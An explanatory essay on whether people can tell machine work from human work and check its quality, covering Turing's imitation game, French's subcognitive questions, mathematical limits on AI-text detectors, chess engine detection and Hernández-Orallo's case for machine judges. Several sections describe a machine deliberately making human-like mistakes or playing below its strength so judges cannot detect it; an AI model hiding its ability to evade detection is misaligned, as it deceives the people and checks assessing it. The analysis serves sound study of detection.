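# Whether people can still recognise machine work once machines outperform them

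## What it means to identify a machine and to check its work

Computer programs now play chess better than any person, and they answer examination questions and write short fiction better than many people can. Someone who comes across such work may want to know who made it and whether it is any good. These are separate questions, as chess moves and short stories show, but everyday talk about "spotting AI" tends to treat them as one.

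The move comes from a game between two chess engines, programs that play far better than any human. The Spectator Australia described a position in which White had an attack on the king, a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and another pawn about to fall. One engine, Stockfish, evaluated the position as practically a certain win for White. The other, Leela Chess Zero, gave a less one-sided evaluation because its search had reached a resource that Stockfish had missed. A grandmaster (a holder of the game's highest title) would be very unlikely to find this resource during a game. If a player in a human tournament made a move of this kind, a spectator would need hours of analysis or an engine's help to tell that it was good. Once the spectator knew that, the move's origin would be fairly easy to guess, since hardly anyone could have thought of it unaided.

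With the story, the difficulty is telling who wrote it. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 readers three stories without naming the writers. ChatGPT-4o, a language model from 2024, wrote two of them, and Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian novelists of the twentieth century, wrote the third. The readers rated the machine's stories slightly higher. Twenty readers and one story by Moravia are too few to show much about literature, but they are enough to illustrate the difficulty. Each reader could decide by reading a story whether it was good, at least in the sense the study measured, but liking it did not help them tell who wrote it.

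Identification is deciding whether a person or a machine produced something. Verification is deciding whether an output is correct or good, whoever produced it. The judge is the person or program that makes either decision. Verification can mean checking a sum, which has a settled answer, or assessing a story, whose merit depends on its readers' standards.

Judges who identify work from cues, the features they take as signs of its maker, can be wrong about what machine work looks like. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* quotes the grandmaster after he lost an early match to that engine. Tang called Leela's knight sacrifice on f2 "a move you don't expect from an engine". He knew he was playing an engine, but a judge who didn't know and shared his expectation would have taken the sacrifice as evidence of a human player.

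Some recent experiments put the two questions to people separately. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, showed participants news texts and gave them two sliding scales, one running from human to machine and the other from legitimate to fake. Across 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, on material from six language models, participants could not reliably tell machine text from human text. A reader in that study could place an article firmly at "machine" and just as firmly at "legitimate", which a single question about whether the article was "real" would have concealed. *A moral Turing test* (2026), which Google DeepMind published, did something similar with written justifications for moral and non-moral choices: participants guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and also recorded whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were consistently better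 than chance but stayed below 75% correct. (Agreement is only a rough stand-in for verification, of course. People agree with bad arguments.)

Although the questions are distinct, a judge's belief about who made a work can affect the verdict on it. In the short-story study *Bot or not*, readers gave better ratings to stories that the researchers had labelled as human. Appel, Malecki and colleagues report a similar finding by Messingschlager and Appel from 2024, in which the same stories absorbed readers less when credited to AI than when credited to a person, at least when the stories were set in the here and now. To learn what people think of the work itself, an experimenter therefore has to hide its origin or vary the label independently of the true origin.

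### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of identification in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), before any program could attempt it. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game. In the first version, all three participants are human. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room and an interrogator (C) sits in another. The interrogator knows the two only as X and Y, asks them written questions, and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that voice and handwriting give nothing away. A tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while B tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Claiming to be the real woman helps her little, since A can type the same words.

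Then a machine takes A's place. By Turing's criterion, the machine succeeds if the interrogator decides wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. To use invented figures, if interrogators pick the wrong person in 40 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine does well when they also go wrong in about 40 of every 100 games against it, so it can succeed without fooling them even half the time.

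The paper also predicts that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Turing offered this as a conjecture about progress, but people often mistake it for the criterion, and later contests turned the implied 30% of errors into a pass mark. Turing's wording also leaves it unclear whether the interrogator knows that a machine is playing. In the version now commonly called the Turing test, the interrogator is told that one of the two witnesses is a computer and has to say which.

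The interrogator may raise almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet and a small chess problem. But the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration of anything that cannot be conveyed in writing, because Turing did not want to penalise a machine for having no skin or a man for running more slowly than an aeroplane. Within those limits, the game tests only identification. The sample witness declines to write the sonnet ("I never could write poetry"), which is a good answer because plenty of people would say the same. Turing assumed that a machine's best strategy would be to answer as a man naturally would. He discusses superior ability mainly when he remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once at arithmetic.

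Turing had already tried a restricted form of the test in *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948. In that version, a chess player faces either another person or a set of written rules that a human operator works through by hand, and has to say which. Turing specified that the players should be rather poor at chess. This was sensible because the rules he had in mind produced weak play, so a strong human opponent would have been easy to identify. The test assumed that the person and the machine were roughly equal in strength, which has not been true in chess for a long time.

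### What it means to surpass people

A machine surpasses people in a stated domain when it reliably scores above the best human, or above the typical human. The choice of standard affects who can check the machine's work. If a program writes better legal summaries than the typical adult but worse ones than a good lawyer, a good lawyer can still check them. If it surpasses the best human, nobody can check its work simply by being better at the task.

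A machine that "reliably" outperforms people can still lose occasionally. In the early match against Leela, Tang won one game and drew six, scoring 4 points out of a possible 44. Lichess concluded that the engine had reached grandmaster level and had most likely passed it, and Tang's one win was no reason to doubt that.

The claim that machines now outperform people can be tested only if it names a domain, because superiority in one domain is very little evidence of superiority in another. Leela Chess Zero cannot add two numbers on request or write verse, and a language model that answers exam questions well may still write dull stories.

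In chess and Go, engines are so much stronger than the best humans that interesting chess matches now need a handicap. In *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games in which the engine gives up its queen and the human gives up only a knight. On tested knowledge, meaning written questions with a settled answer, leading language models score above the typical educated adult in most subjects and above the typical specialist in a growing number. In writing, readers prefer some machine-made stories to stories by published authors, but the claim that machines outperform people here rests on that preference, and other findings count against it.

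Chess shows how large the margin between machines and people can become. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, played the engine Leela, which started each game a piece short. According to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura lost 14 to 2 when the missing piece was a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it was a rook. Those were blitz games, with three minutes a side and two seconds added per move, and short time limits hurt people more than programs. In November 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), 19 strong players met the engine in longer games, with 90 minutes each and 30 seconds added per move. They mostly had a rook's advantage, and prize money gave them a reason to play seriously. The organisers no longer assumed, as people had for decades, that a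 master would win from such a start.

People can still understand some of what a machine does even when it outperforms them by this much. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) examined AlphaZero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, without human examples. The researchers compared its games with human games mathematically and found features that the human games lacked. They extracted some of the underlying ideas, chose positions that illustrated them, and gave these to four of the world's top grandmasters to study. All four then did better than before. So people could not produce the ideas themselves, but they could learn to use them when given prepared examples and time.

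Writing has no objective score, and the evidence is mixed. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports on an informal blind test run by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence. On average, the 964 voters rated the machine stories above those of published fantasy writers. As a group, they got the origin of three stories right and three wrong, with no clear verdict on the other two. University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes an experiment in which writing experts judged the human stories better when the model worked from simple instructions, while many everyday readers preferred the machine's. After the researchers trained the model on real authors' books, even the experts often chose its work.

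James O'Sullivan used stylometry, the statistical study of style, to compare hundreds of human short stories with machine ones. University College Cork's *New study reveals that AI cannot fully write like a human* reports that the human authors had a far greater stylistic range. This is consistent with the preference results, because range is a property of a whole collection, and readers who like each machine story on its own may never notice how much the stories resemble one another.

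### How judges are scored

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. When human and machine items are equally common, a judge who tosses a coin will be right about 50% of the time, which is called the chance level. Experimenters usually want to know first whether people beat chance, but people can do so and still make many errors. Participants in *A moral Turing test* consistently beat chance, but more than one in four of their identifications was wrong.

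Accuracy is misleading when the mix of human and machine work is uneven. Given 900 human texts and 100 machine texts, a judge who calls everything human is right 90% of the time but never catches a machine. It is better to measure separately the share of machine work the judge catches and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human work the judge wrongly calls machine work. What these figures mean in practice depends on the base rate, the share of machine work among everything judged. Turing's game fixes the base rate at 50% by pairing one machine with one person, so an interrogator who misses the machine also accuses the person, and one figure is enough. A teacher judging a pile of essays needs both figures, because the base rate isn't fixed and missing a machine's essay doesn't mean accusing a student who wrote their own.

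Suppose machines wrote 100 of 1,000 texts and people wrote the other 900. The weaker of two judges catches 60% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 35% of the human ones. The stronger catches 97% and wrongly flags 1%.

| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught, of 100 | 60 | 97 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged, of 900 | 315 | 9 |
| Accusations in all | 375 | 106 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 16% | about 92% |
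| Accuracy over all 1,000 texts | 64.5% | 98.8% |

The weaker judge would score 62.5% in an experiment with equal numbers of human and machine texts. That is clearly above chance, and a researcher might fairly report that people can detect machine writing to some degree. In this pile, however, 315 of the judge's 375 accusations are against people who wrote their own work.

The general rule is short. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of machine work caught and *f* for the false-positive rate. The share of accusations that are right is then

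*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For the weaker judge this gives 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.315), or 16%. If machines had written half of the texts, the same judge with the same error rates would be right in about 63% of accusations. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts came from machines, the stronger judge would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10 people, so roughly half of the accusations would be false. Outside an experiment nobody knows *b* with any precision, so a teacher or an editor cannot work out from a judge's laboratory record how far to trust a particular accusation.

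The same arithmetic works for verification if faulty work takes the place of machine work, so a false positive is a sound answer that the judge rejects. But to score verification, an experimenter needs the correct answer from an independent source, whereas identification requires only a record of who wrote what. Examinations come with an answer key, and in chess a stronger engine can supply one. For short stories, researchers have only other people's ratings, so they can report that a reader disagrees with the experts or the majority, but not that the reader is wrong.

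## How superior ability changes what can be identified, in theory

When Turing described the imitation game in 1950, machines already did arithmetic faster than people and with far fewer errors. He considered the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by setting it sums, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator.

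One of Turing's sample exchanges shows what such a mistake might look like. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the slip, and it may be a misprint, but anyone who forgets to carry the 1 into the hundreds column will get this answer. A reply of 12 would not have helped the machine pass as human, because nobody makes that mistake. Turing thought that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable choice of mistake.

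### Why imitation works in one direction

Turing also considered the imitation game in reverse, with a man posing as a machine. The man fails because he cannot do sums quickly and correctly at will, whereas a machine posing as a man can give slow, wrong answers on purpose. More generally, a stronger player can imitate a weaker one by withholding answers it knows, but a weaker player cannot imitate a stronger one for long, because it has to guess the answers it doesn't know and will eventually guess wrong.

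Displaying superior ability is much better evidence of what a witness is than failing to display it. If a witness multiplies two ten-digit numbers in a second, a machine almost certainly did the work, though the witness may be a person using a calculator. The interrogator learns very little from a fumbled answer, because a person would fumble the multiplication and so would a machine that was imitating a person well.

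To pass as a weaker human player, a strong chess engine also needs a good model of how such players go wrong. If it plays a random legal move every tenth turn, it will lose plenty of games, but its errors won't look human, because people usually blunder for a reason, such as watching the wrong side of the board.

Whether superior ability exposes a machine depends, then, on what the machine does with it and on what the judge can perceive.

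| | Judge can perceive superiority | Judge cannot perceive superiority |
|---|---|---|
| Machine shows its full ability | The ability itself exposes the machine | The ability goes unnoticed or looks like error, so the judge needs other cues |
| Machine hides its ability | The judge may still notice mistakes that people don't make | The judge has only cues unrelated to ability |

Arithmetic belongs in the top left-hand cell, since an interrogator can check any sum with pencil and paper. The chess resource that Leela found and Stockfish missed belongs in the top right-hand cell for almost everyone, since an unaided spectator might well attribute it to human error.

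A skilled judge has a different advantage when the machine hides its ability, as a language model can if instructed to write like a particular kind of person. A teacher who has marked thousands of sums knows which mistakes pupils make and may notice one that they wouldn't make. An unskilled judge has to rely on cues such as tone or typing speed.

A judge who uses superior ability as a cue must also verify it. The correctness of an answer can help identify its maker only after the judge has established that the answer is correct. This requirement is important to the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo's argument about who can act as judge.

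### French's questions about associations

The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that an interrogator could expose a machine however able it was. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent. But he argued that no one could build such a machine in the foreseeable future, because only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

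He made the point with a parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers devise a test for flight. They will certify a machine only if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on a pair of radar screens. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test, although they all fly. The jet is much faster than a gull but cannot fly in all the ways that a gull can. A chess engine, by contrast, can make any move that a weak player can make. The asymmetry between strong and weak players therefore holds only where the stronger one can do everything the weaker one does.

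French argued that a machine lacks part of the human repertoire, the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. He called questions that reveal them "subcognitive". Before the game, the interrogator puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people from the human witness's culture. Some questions ask people to rate invented words as names, from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a breakfast cereal, partly because it calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", while "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear. Others ask them to rate ordinary things in odd roles, such as dry leaves as hiding places (French suggests about 4) or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. The interrogator then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

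He also proposed a timed version. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The interrogator could compare each witness's response times with those of the sample.

French argued that banning these questions would not prevent the machine from being identified, because any sufficiently broad conversation draws on the same associations. These associations also depend on the body. He imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. Cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers would all be different for it, and a patient interrogator could detect the difference from typed answers alone. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) restated the argument with more emphasis on such physical differences.

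The argument depends on how a machine could acquire the associations. French considered it virtually impossible to program them in explicitly, and the only alternative he took seriously was living a human life. But people write about their lives, and a machine can learn from what they have written. Peter Turney tried an early version of this in 2001, with a simple program that looked up how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. The reply to him, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions because it ignored context and the relations between words.

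That was a fair criticism of counting word pairs, but it applies much less to current language models, which learn to predict each word from the whole passage before it. Such a model can learn that children hide in piles of leaves because many people have written about it. French's step from "has not lived as we have" to "cannot answer as we do" therefore no longer holds in general. It may still hold for experience that leaves little trace in writing. Response times measured in thousandths of a second are a plausible example, although an ordinary typed conversation conceals them.

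French's rule for choosing between the witnesses can also fail when a language model's ratings are more typical than a person's. If, to use invented numbers, a typical person's rating differs from the average by 2 points on each question and a model's differs by only 1, the model will look more human than the person, and the interrogator will accuse the wrong witness. A better rule would also treat excessive typicality as suspicious. University College Cork reported a narrow stylistic range in machine-written stories, which suggests that this could be a useful cue, at least for a judge with many stories to compare.

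### The limit on any judge

French's interrogator compares two patterns of answers, and mathematics puts a limit on how much any comparison of this kind can reveal. Imagine all the texts that people might write in reply to some request, each with its probability, and then the same for a machine. The total variation distance between these two distributions, or TV, is the largest difference that any feature shows between them:

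TV = max over *E* of |*P*(machine output has feature *E*) − *P*(human output has feature *E*)|.

The feature can be anything, including a complicated combination of properties that no person would think to check. Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

An example from Turing illustrates the measure, though he used it for another purpose. A differential analyser was an analogue calculating machine whose answers varied slightly. Turing suggested that a digital computer, asked for the value of π, could pass for one by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Suppose these were the analyser's real frequencies. A computer that always answered 3.14 would give that answer 100% of the time, while the analyser would give it 55% of the time, so TV would be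 0.45. If the computer always gave the more accurate 3.1416, TV would be 1 and a single answer would identify it. If it copied the analyser's frequencies, TV would be 0 and the question would not help the interrogator.

The limit on accuracy follows in a few lines. Any judge in effect picks a feature *E* and calls everything that has it machine work. The judge then catches a share *c* of machine texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and *c* − *f* cannot exceed TV. When human and machine texts are equally common,

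accuracy = ½*c* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*c* − *f*) ≤ (1 + TV)/2.

If TV is 0.2, nobody can do better than 60%, whatever their skill or equipment. A judge could reach this limit in principle. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the best judge compares the probability of the text under each distribution and names the maker with the higher one. Real judges can only approximate this, since nobody has a complete list of what people might write and how often.

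Most judges can also vary how readily they make an accusation. A cautious teacher flags few essays and misses many machine-written ones, while a suspicious teacher catches more of them but also produces more false positives. Plotting *c* against *f* for every degree of caution gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The area under it is the chance that the judge finds a randomly chosen machine text more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

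Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any judge

area under the ROC curve ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Again, *c* can be at most *f* + TV, and at most 1. The formula gives the area under that line. For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. This doesn't conflict with the 60% accuracy, which is a different quantity.

For someone who has to make accusations, the inequality behind the formula is more useful than the area under the ROC curve. It says that the share of machine texts a judge catches can't exceed the false-positive rate plus TV. With TV at 0.2, a judge who keeps the false-positive rate to 1% can catch at most 21% of machine texts. A university might want to catch 90% at that false-positive rate, which requires a TV of at least 0.89.

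Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that detection would become harder as language models improved, on the assumption that better models come closer to the human distribution. They acknowledged that this assumption is very difficult to check, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the true TV from samples. As indirect evidence, they showed that larger networks learned distributions closer to the true one in an artificial language simple enough for exact calculation. They also estimated TV for GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, after sorting its tokens (the word fragments it writes in) into five groups and replacing each token with its group. The larger GPT-2 models were closer to human web text at every sequence length. GPT-2 is now old, but the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, which used more recent models, is consistent with this result. However, that experiment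 tested readers and did not measure the distance between the texts.

The assumption is reasonable for a model meant to reproduce human writing, but much less reasonable for a machine built to outperform humans. An engine that plays chess no human could play has moved away from the human distribution, and a program that wrote proofs or legal arguments beyond any mathematician or lawyer would do the same. In Turing's example with π, the more accurate computer was easier to expose. Superior ability increases TV when the machine shows it, but it also allows the machine to reduce TV again, provided the machine has information about how people perform.

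### One text or many

The bound on the area under the curve applies to a single decision, but a judge may have more than one text from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account, where each post may give almost no evidence of whether a person or a program runs it, but an investigator can collect hundreds of posts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also objects that the bound leaves out both the number of texts and their length.

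If a feature appears in 60% of a machine's posts and 40% of a person's, and the posts differ in no other way, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and a judge with one post is right 60% of the time. A judge who has five independent posts from one account, and goes by whether most of them have the feature, is right about 68% of the time. Accuracy rises to 85% with 25 posts and about 98% with 101.

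Chakraborty and colleagues proved in general that as the number of independent samples *n* grows, the total variation distance between a collection of machine samples and a collection of human ones approaches 1, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. If this distance is δ for a single sample, on the order of 1/δ² samples are enough for any fixed standard of reliability, so halving δ means collecting up to four times as many. The only exception is a machine whose distribution is exactly the same as the human one, because δ is then 0 and no amount of text helps.

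The two theorems are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound holds for any pair of distributions, including distributions over collections of a hundred posts, where the total variation distance can be close to 1 even if it is tiny for each post. The disagreement is about which situation is typical, and that depends on the judge's circumstances, which range from a teacher with one short essay, near the pessimistic end, to a platform with an account's complete history, near the optimistic end.

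A judge may not get the full benefit of having many samples. The samples all have to come from one source, and they don't if a person writes half of the posts and a program writes the rest. They should also be independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the theorem to samples that depend on one another, as sentences on one topic do, and found that the judge then needs more of them. The theorem also describes the best possible judge, who knows both distributions, so a particular judge may not be able to use the evidence that a large enough collection contains.

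### What the judge can perceive

A judge never uses everything in a text or a game, and so in effect judges a reduced version of it. A reader takes in the tone and the argument but doesn't count the commas, and a beginner watching chess may notice little more than captures and checks.

Reducing an output cannot add evidence about its maker, because any feature a judge can find in the reduced version corresponds to some feature of the original. By the data-processing inequality, total variation distance (TV) stays the same or falls when every output goes through the same reduction. Chakraborty and colleagues use this inequality to show that a smaller collection of samples never has a larger TV than a bigger one, since discarding samples is a form of reduction. The GPT-2 estimates are also harder to interpret because replacing tokens with five groups discards most of what is in a text. The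 true distances may have been much larger than the estimated ones and need not have followed the same trend.

A judge can recognise superior play only if the reduced version still contains the superiority. In an invented example, simpler than the statistics investigators use in real chess, a machine plays the best move 90% of the time and a strong human 55%. The judge starts with even odds that the player is a machine and, for simplicity, treats every move as independent.

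A judge who knows the best move in each position can update the odds after every turn. When the player finds the best move, the odds in favour of a machine go up by a factor of 0.9/0.55, or about 1.64. When the player misses it, they change by a factor of 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22, so one miss cancels roughly three hits. It is convenient to add the natural logarithms of these factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves. The unit of evidence is then the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. If the player really is a machine, the average evidence per move is

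0.9 × ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.29 nats.

From a single move, the judge can be right at most 67.5% of the time, because the total variation distance (TV) is only 0.35. But evidence can accumulate quickly within one game. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, of evidence, which takes about 24 moves.

Twenty-four moves is an average, and individual games vary a lot. A player who finds 22 best moves out of 24 raises the odds to about 2,500 to 1, while one who finds 20 raises them to only 46 to 1. If the judge looks only at the final count after 24 moves, the odds pass 1,000 to 1 in a little over half of the machine's games. The starting odds matter too. If only one player in 1,000 is a machine, evidence of 1,000 to 1 brings the judge only to even odds.

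If a weaker judge of the same games can tell whether a move is best with 75% reliability, the machine will seem to play the best move 70% of the time and the human 52.5%, which is a much smaller difference. A judge who can only guess will see no difference between them.

| How often the judge is right about whether a move is best | Machine's apparent rate of best moves | Human's apparent rate | TV per move | Evidence per move | Moves needed for 1,000 to 1 |
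|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90% | 55% | 0.35 | 0.29 nats | about 24 |
| 75% of the time | 70% | 52.5% | 0.175 | 0.064 nats | about 109 |
| 50% of the time (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 0 | none | no number is enough |

The guessing judge faces the case that Chakraborty and colleagues set aside as the exception. The two players differ greatly, but after the reduction their distributions on this cue are identical, so a thousand games give the judge no more information than one move. More samples help only a judge who can perceive at least some of the difference in each. The guessing judge may still identify the machine by another cue, perhaps that it takes exactly four seconds over every move.

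An engine can recover a feature of the moves that weaker judges cannot extract alone, so a judge with a sufficiently strong engine moves from the bottom row of the table to the top without learning any more chess. The engine adds no information about who was playing, since it works only from the moves, which the judge could already see.

A machine is harder to detect if it plays the best move less often. If it does so only 65% of the time, even a judge who always knows the best move gets about 0.02 nats of evidence per turn and needs roughly 335 moves to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. At 55%, the count of best moves provides no evidence, and the judge has to examine which moves the player missed and whether a human would have missed them. But by then the machine has lost most of the advantage that made it worth using, so a cheat who wants to win through an engine's superior play has to leave some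 evidence of it.

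## The argument that judges must become machines

A weak chess player can use an engine to assess moves they would not otherwise understand, but the player still makes the final decision. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), José Hernández-Orallo argues that people should eventually hand that decision to machines too.

He studies how to measure machine intelligence, so he writes more about verification than about identification. An earlier survey of his, *AI Evaluation* (2014), divides the tests in use into human discrimination, problem benchmarks and peer confrontation. The imitation game is an example of human discrimination. In a problem benchmark, programs work through a standard set of items, and in peer confrontation they compete with each other. Two chess engines hardly need a judge, because the rules determine the winner. The argument therefore applies mainly to imitation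 games and benchmarks.

### The cognitive-judge problem

A benchmark stops being useful once programs do well on it. In the 2010s, researchers repeatedly got programs up to the human score and then introduced a harder benchmark. GLUE, a collection of language tasks, was followed by SuperGLUE, and the cycle has continued since. Each time, somebody has to think up harder items and find a way to check the answers. Hernández-Orallo doubts that people can keep this up. In chess, for instance, it is unclear whether a person could still find a way out of a position that computers miss.

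He calls the underlying oversight the "cognitive-judge problem". He thinks test designers overlook the mental effort of producing items and verifying answers, or don't distinguish it from the effort of solving the items. Producing, solving or verifying can each be the hardest part. Designing a small maze that defeats a robot takes ingenuity, and the robot has to work to escape, but anyone can see whether it is out. In translating poetry, producing the item may be as easy as opening a book, while judging the translation takes someone who knows both languages and understands poetry. A few tests need no thought from the tester. For example, a program can generate a random world of blocks and record whether an agent survives 1,000 steps in it.

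His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Testing a machine takes effort to produce items, solve them and verify the answers, and any of these can be the hardest.
2. As machines improve, only harder items reveal much about them, so producing items and verifying answers become harder too.
3. Human judges improve with selection, training and practice, but their mental resources, motivation and ability eventually hold them at a plateau.
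4. Machines can pass that plateau.
5. A test that takes people as its standard cannot measure what lies beyond human performance.
6. Machines should therefore replace people as judges, and people should no longer be the standard for machines to imitate.

In his abstract, machines replace people as the standard to imitate, but in the body of the paper he mostly recommends dropping imitation. He thinks it would be absurd to build a self-driving car to drive like an average person when engineers can measure accidents, efficiency and pollution directly.

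Step 3 is plausible, but Hernández-Orallo doesn't say how high the plateau is, and a domain needs better judges only when the machine's work has risen above that plateau. For step 4, he cites research from 2015 and 2019 in which programs were much better than people at inferring social media users' personalities, and even their IQ. Those results are now old, and researchers have since compared human and machine judges of text directly.

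The argument also has a gap before its conclusion. Steps 3 and 4 give a reason to prefer a machine judge to an unaided person, but an assisted judge might do better than either. Hernández-Orallo describes adversarial NLI, a benchmark for which people wrote questions that were easy for humans but fooled a language model, and could try their questions on the model as they worked. He is more interested in removing people from the process completely.

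### Beyond the human score

How far step 5 holds depends on the task. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes four situations that can arise when a machine reaches the human score.

| Category | What lies above the human score | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Nothing, because people are the standard | The Turing test |
| Projectional | Higher numbers, in units that mean little | Pac-Man |
| Transitional | Harder versions of the same items | Photographs with added noise or blur |
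| Universal | More of a scale that never depended on people | Diagnosis of brain cancer |

In 2017 a program reached the maximum Pac-Man score of 999,990. Hernández-Orallo puts the average human score at about 15,693 and the best at 266,330, so the program scored about 64 times the average and nearly four times the best. These ratios don't measure how much better the program plays, because the game's designers chose what earns points and how many.

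Brain cancer is different because whether a patient develops it within, say, five years doesn't depend on what doctors predicted. A program could be right more often than every specialist, and a hospital could establish this from its records once the five years had passed.

Identification by imitation belongs in the ceiling category because a machine cannot be more human than people are. At best, it can reduce the total variation distance between its output and human output to 0.

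Some verification has the same limit. A good translation affects its readers as the original affects readers of the other language, and Hernández-Orallo finds it hard to see how anyone could remove people from that standard. The same is presumably true of short stories. People can let a machine judge such work, and it might predict readers' responses better than any single critic could, but the readers' actual responses would still determine whether the prediction was right.

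### Two designs for a machine judge

Hernández-Orallo takes his model from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method of making images that is no longer the leading one. One network, the generator, produces pictures, and another, the discriminator, classifies pictures as real or generated. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer errors and the generator to cause more of them, so both improve. "Turing learning" is the general name for this arrangement, which doesn't have to involve pictures or neural networks.

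In his first design, "Turing testing", a machine judge questions a genuine player and an imitator and decides which is which. French's interrogator had a fixed list of questions, but this judge chooses each question based on the answers so far. It also learns from its mistakes whenever it finds out whether it was right. The judge may be trained extensively beforehand, but during the test the organisers control its access to the outside world so that it can't look up the imitator on the internet. They can also decide whether the imitator learns from the results.

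An imitator may fool a judge because the imitator is good or because the judge is bad, and a single result doesn't show which. Letting the judge learn reduces this problem, because a judge that has had many chances to improve is less likely to fail from lack of practice.

"Adversarial testing" does away with the genuine player. With nothing to imitate, the machine simply tries to score well, while the judge looks for the items that reveal most about its ability. These are not the hardest items. If the machine has probability *p* of getting an item right, the most that its result can reveal is

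*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits,

where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. *H* is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9 and only 0.08 when *p* is 0.99. If people can think only of items that a machine gets right 99% of the time, they need more than 12 of them to learn as much as they might from one well-chosen item. Overall scores can look excellent in the meantime.

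Hernández-Orallo gives an example of a revealing question. When someone asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, who was president of the United States in 1600, it named Queen Elizabeth I. Current models are much better and would be unlikely to make this mistake, so testers have to keep finding new questions. Hernández-Orallo wants a machine to take over that search.

In adversarial testing, a judge with no person to compare the machine with needs measures of difficulty and progress as well as clever questions. Only the transitional and universal categories provide these measures. Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed such a test in 2010, but ten years later Hernández-Orallo considered these instruments still at an early stage of development.

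### Watt's inverted test

According to Hernández-Orallo, Stuart Watt was the first to propose that a machine act as the judge, in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996). Watt argued that the ordinary test depends on the observer's psychology. People have evolved a faculty for understanding and predicting one another, which he called naive psychology, and it affects how readily they attribute a mind to a machine. In his thesis, *Seeing things as people* (1998), he reported that people's estimates of how similar something is to them correlate closely with their estimates of its mental ability. He concluded that Turing's game is better seen as a common-sense test for a mind than as a scientific one.

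Watt's inverted test makes the machine the interrogator and examines its judgements. As Hernández-Orallo describes it, a machine that can tell people from machines shows intelligence by doing so. In Turing testing, the judge is only a measuring instrument, and nobody draws conclusions about the judge's mind.

Hernández-Orallo denies that success as a judge is enough to show intelligence. He takes programs that infer personality from social media as a sign that a machine could tell people from machines without being intelligent. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, are a modest example. A program decides who is human, usually by setting a task that is trivial for people but hard for current AI.

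Hernández-Orallo leaves open whether an unintelligent judge can tell who understands, even if it can tell who is a person. He also leaves open how much intelligence it takes to test intelligence. He supports the case for simple judges with his own C-test, which has items such as "Continue the series: abbcccdddde...". A program can generate this series and the correct continuation, four more e's, from a rule without understanding anything. He also cites a 2020 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which the language models of the time did no better than guessing when sentences differed in wording but not in logic. Those models are out of date, but the experiment still shows that a tester can expose a weakness in a machine without being more capable overall.

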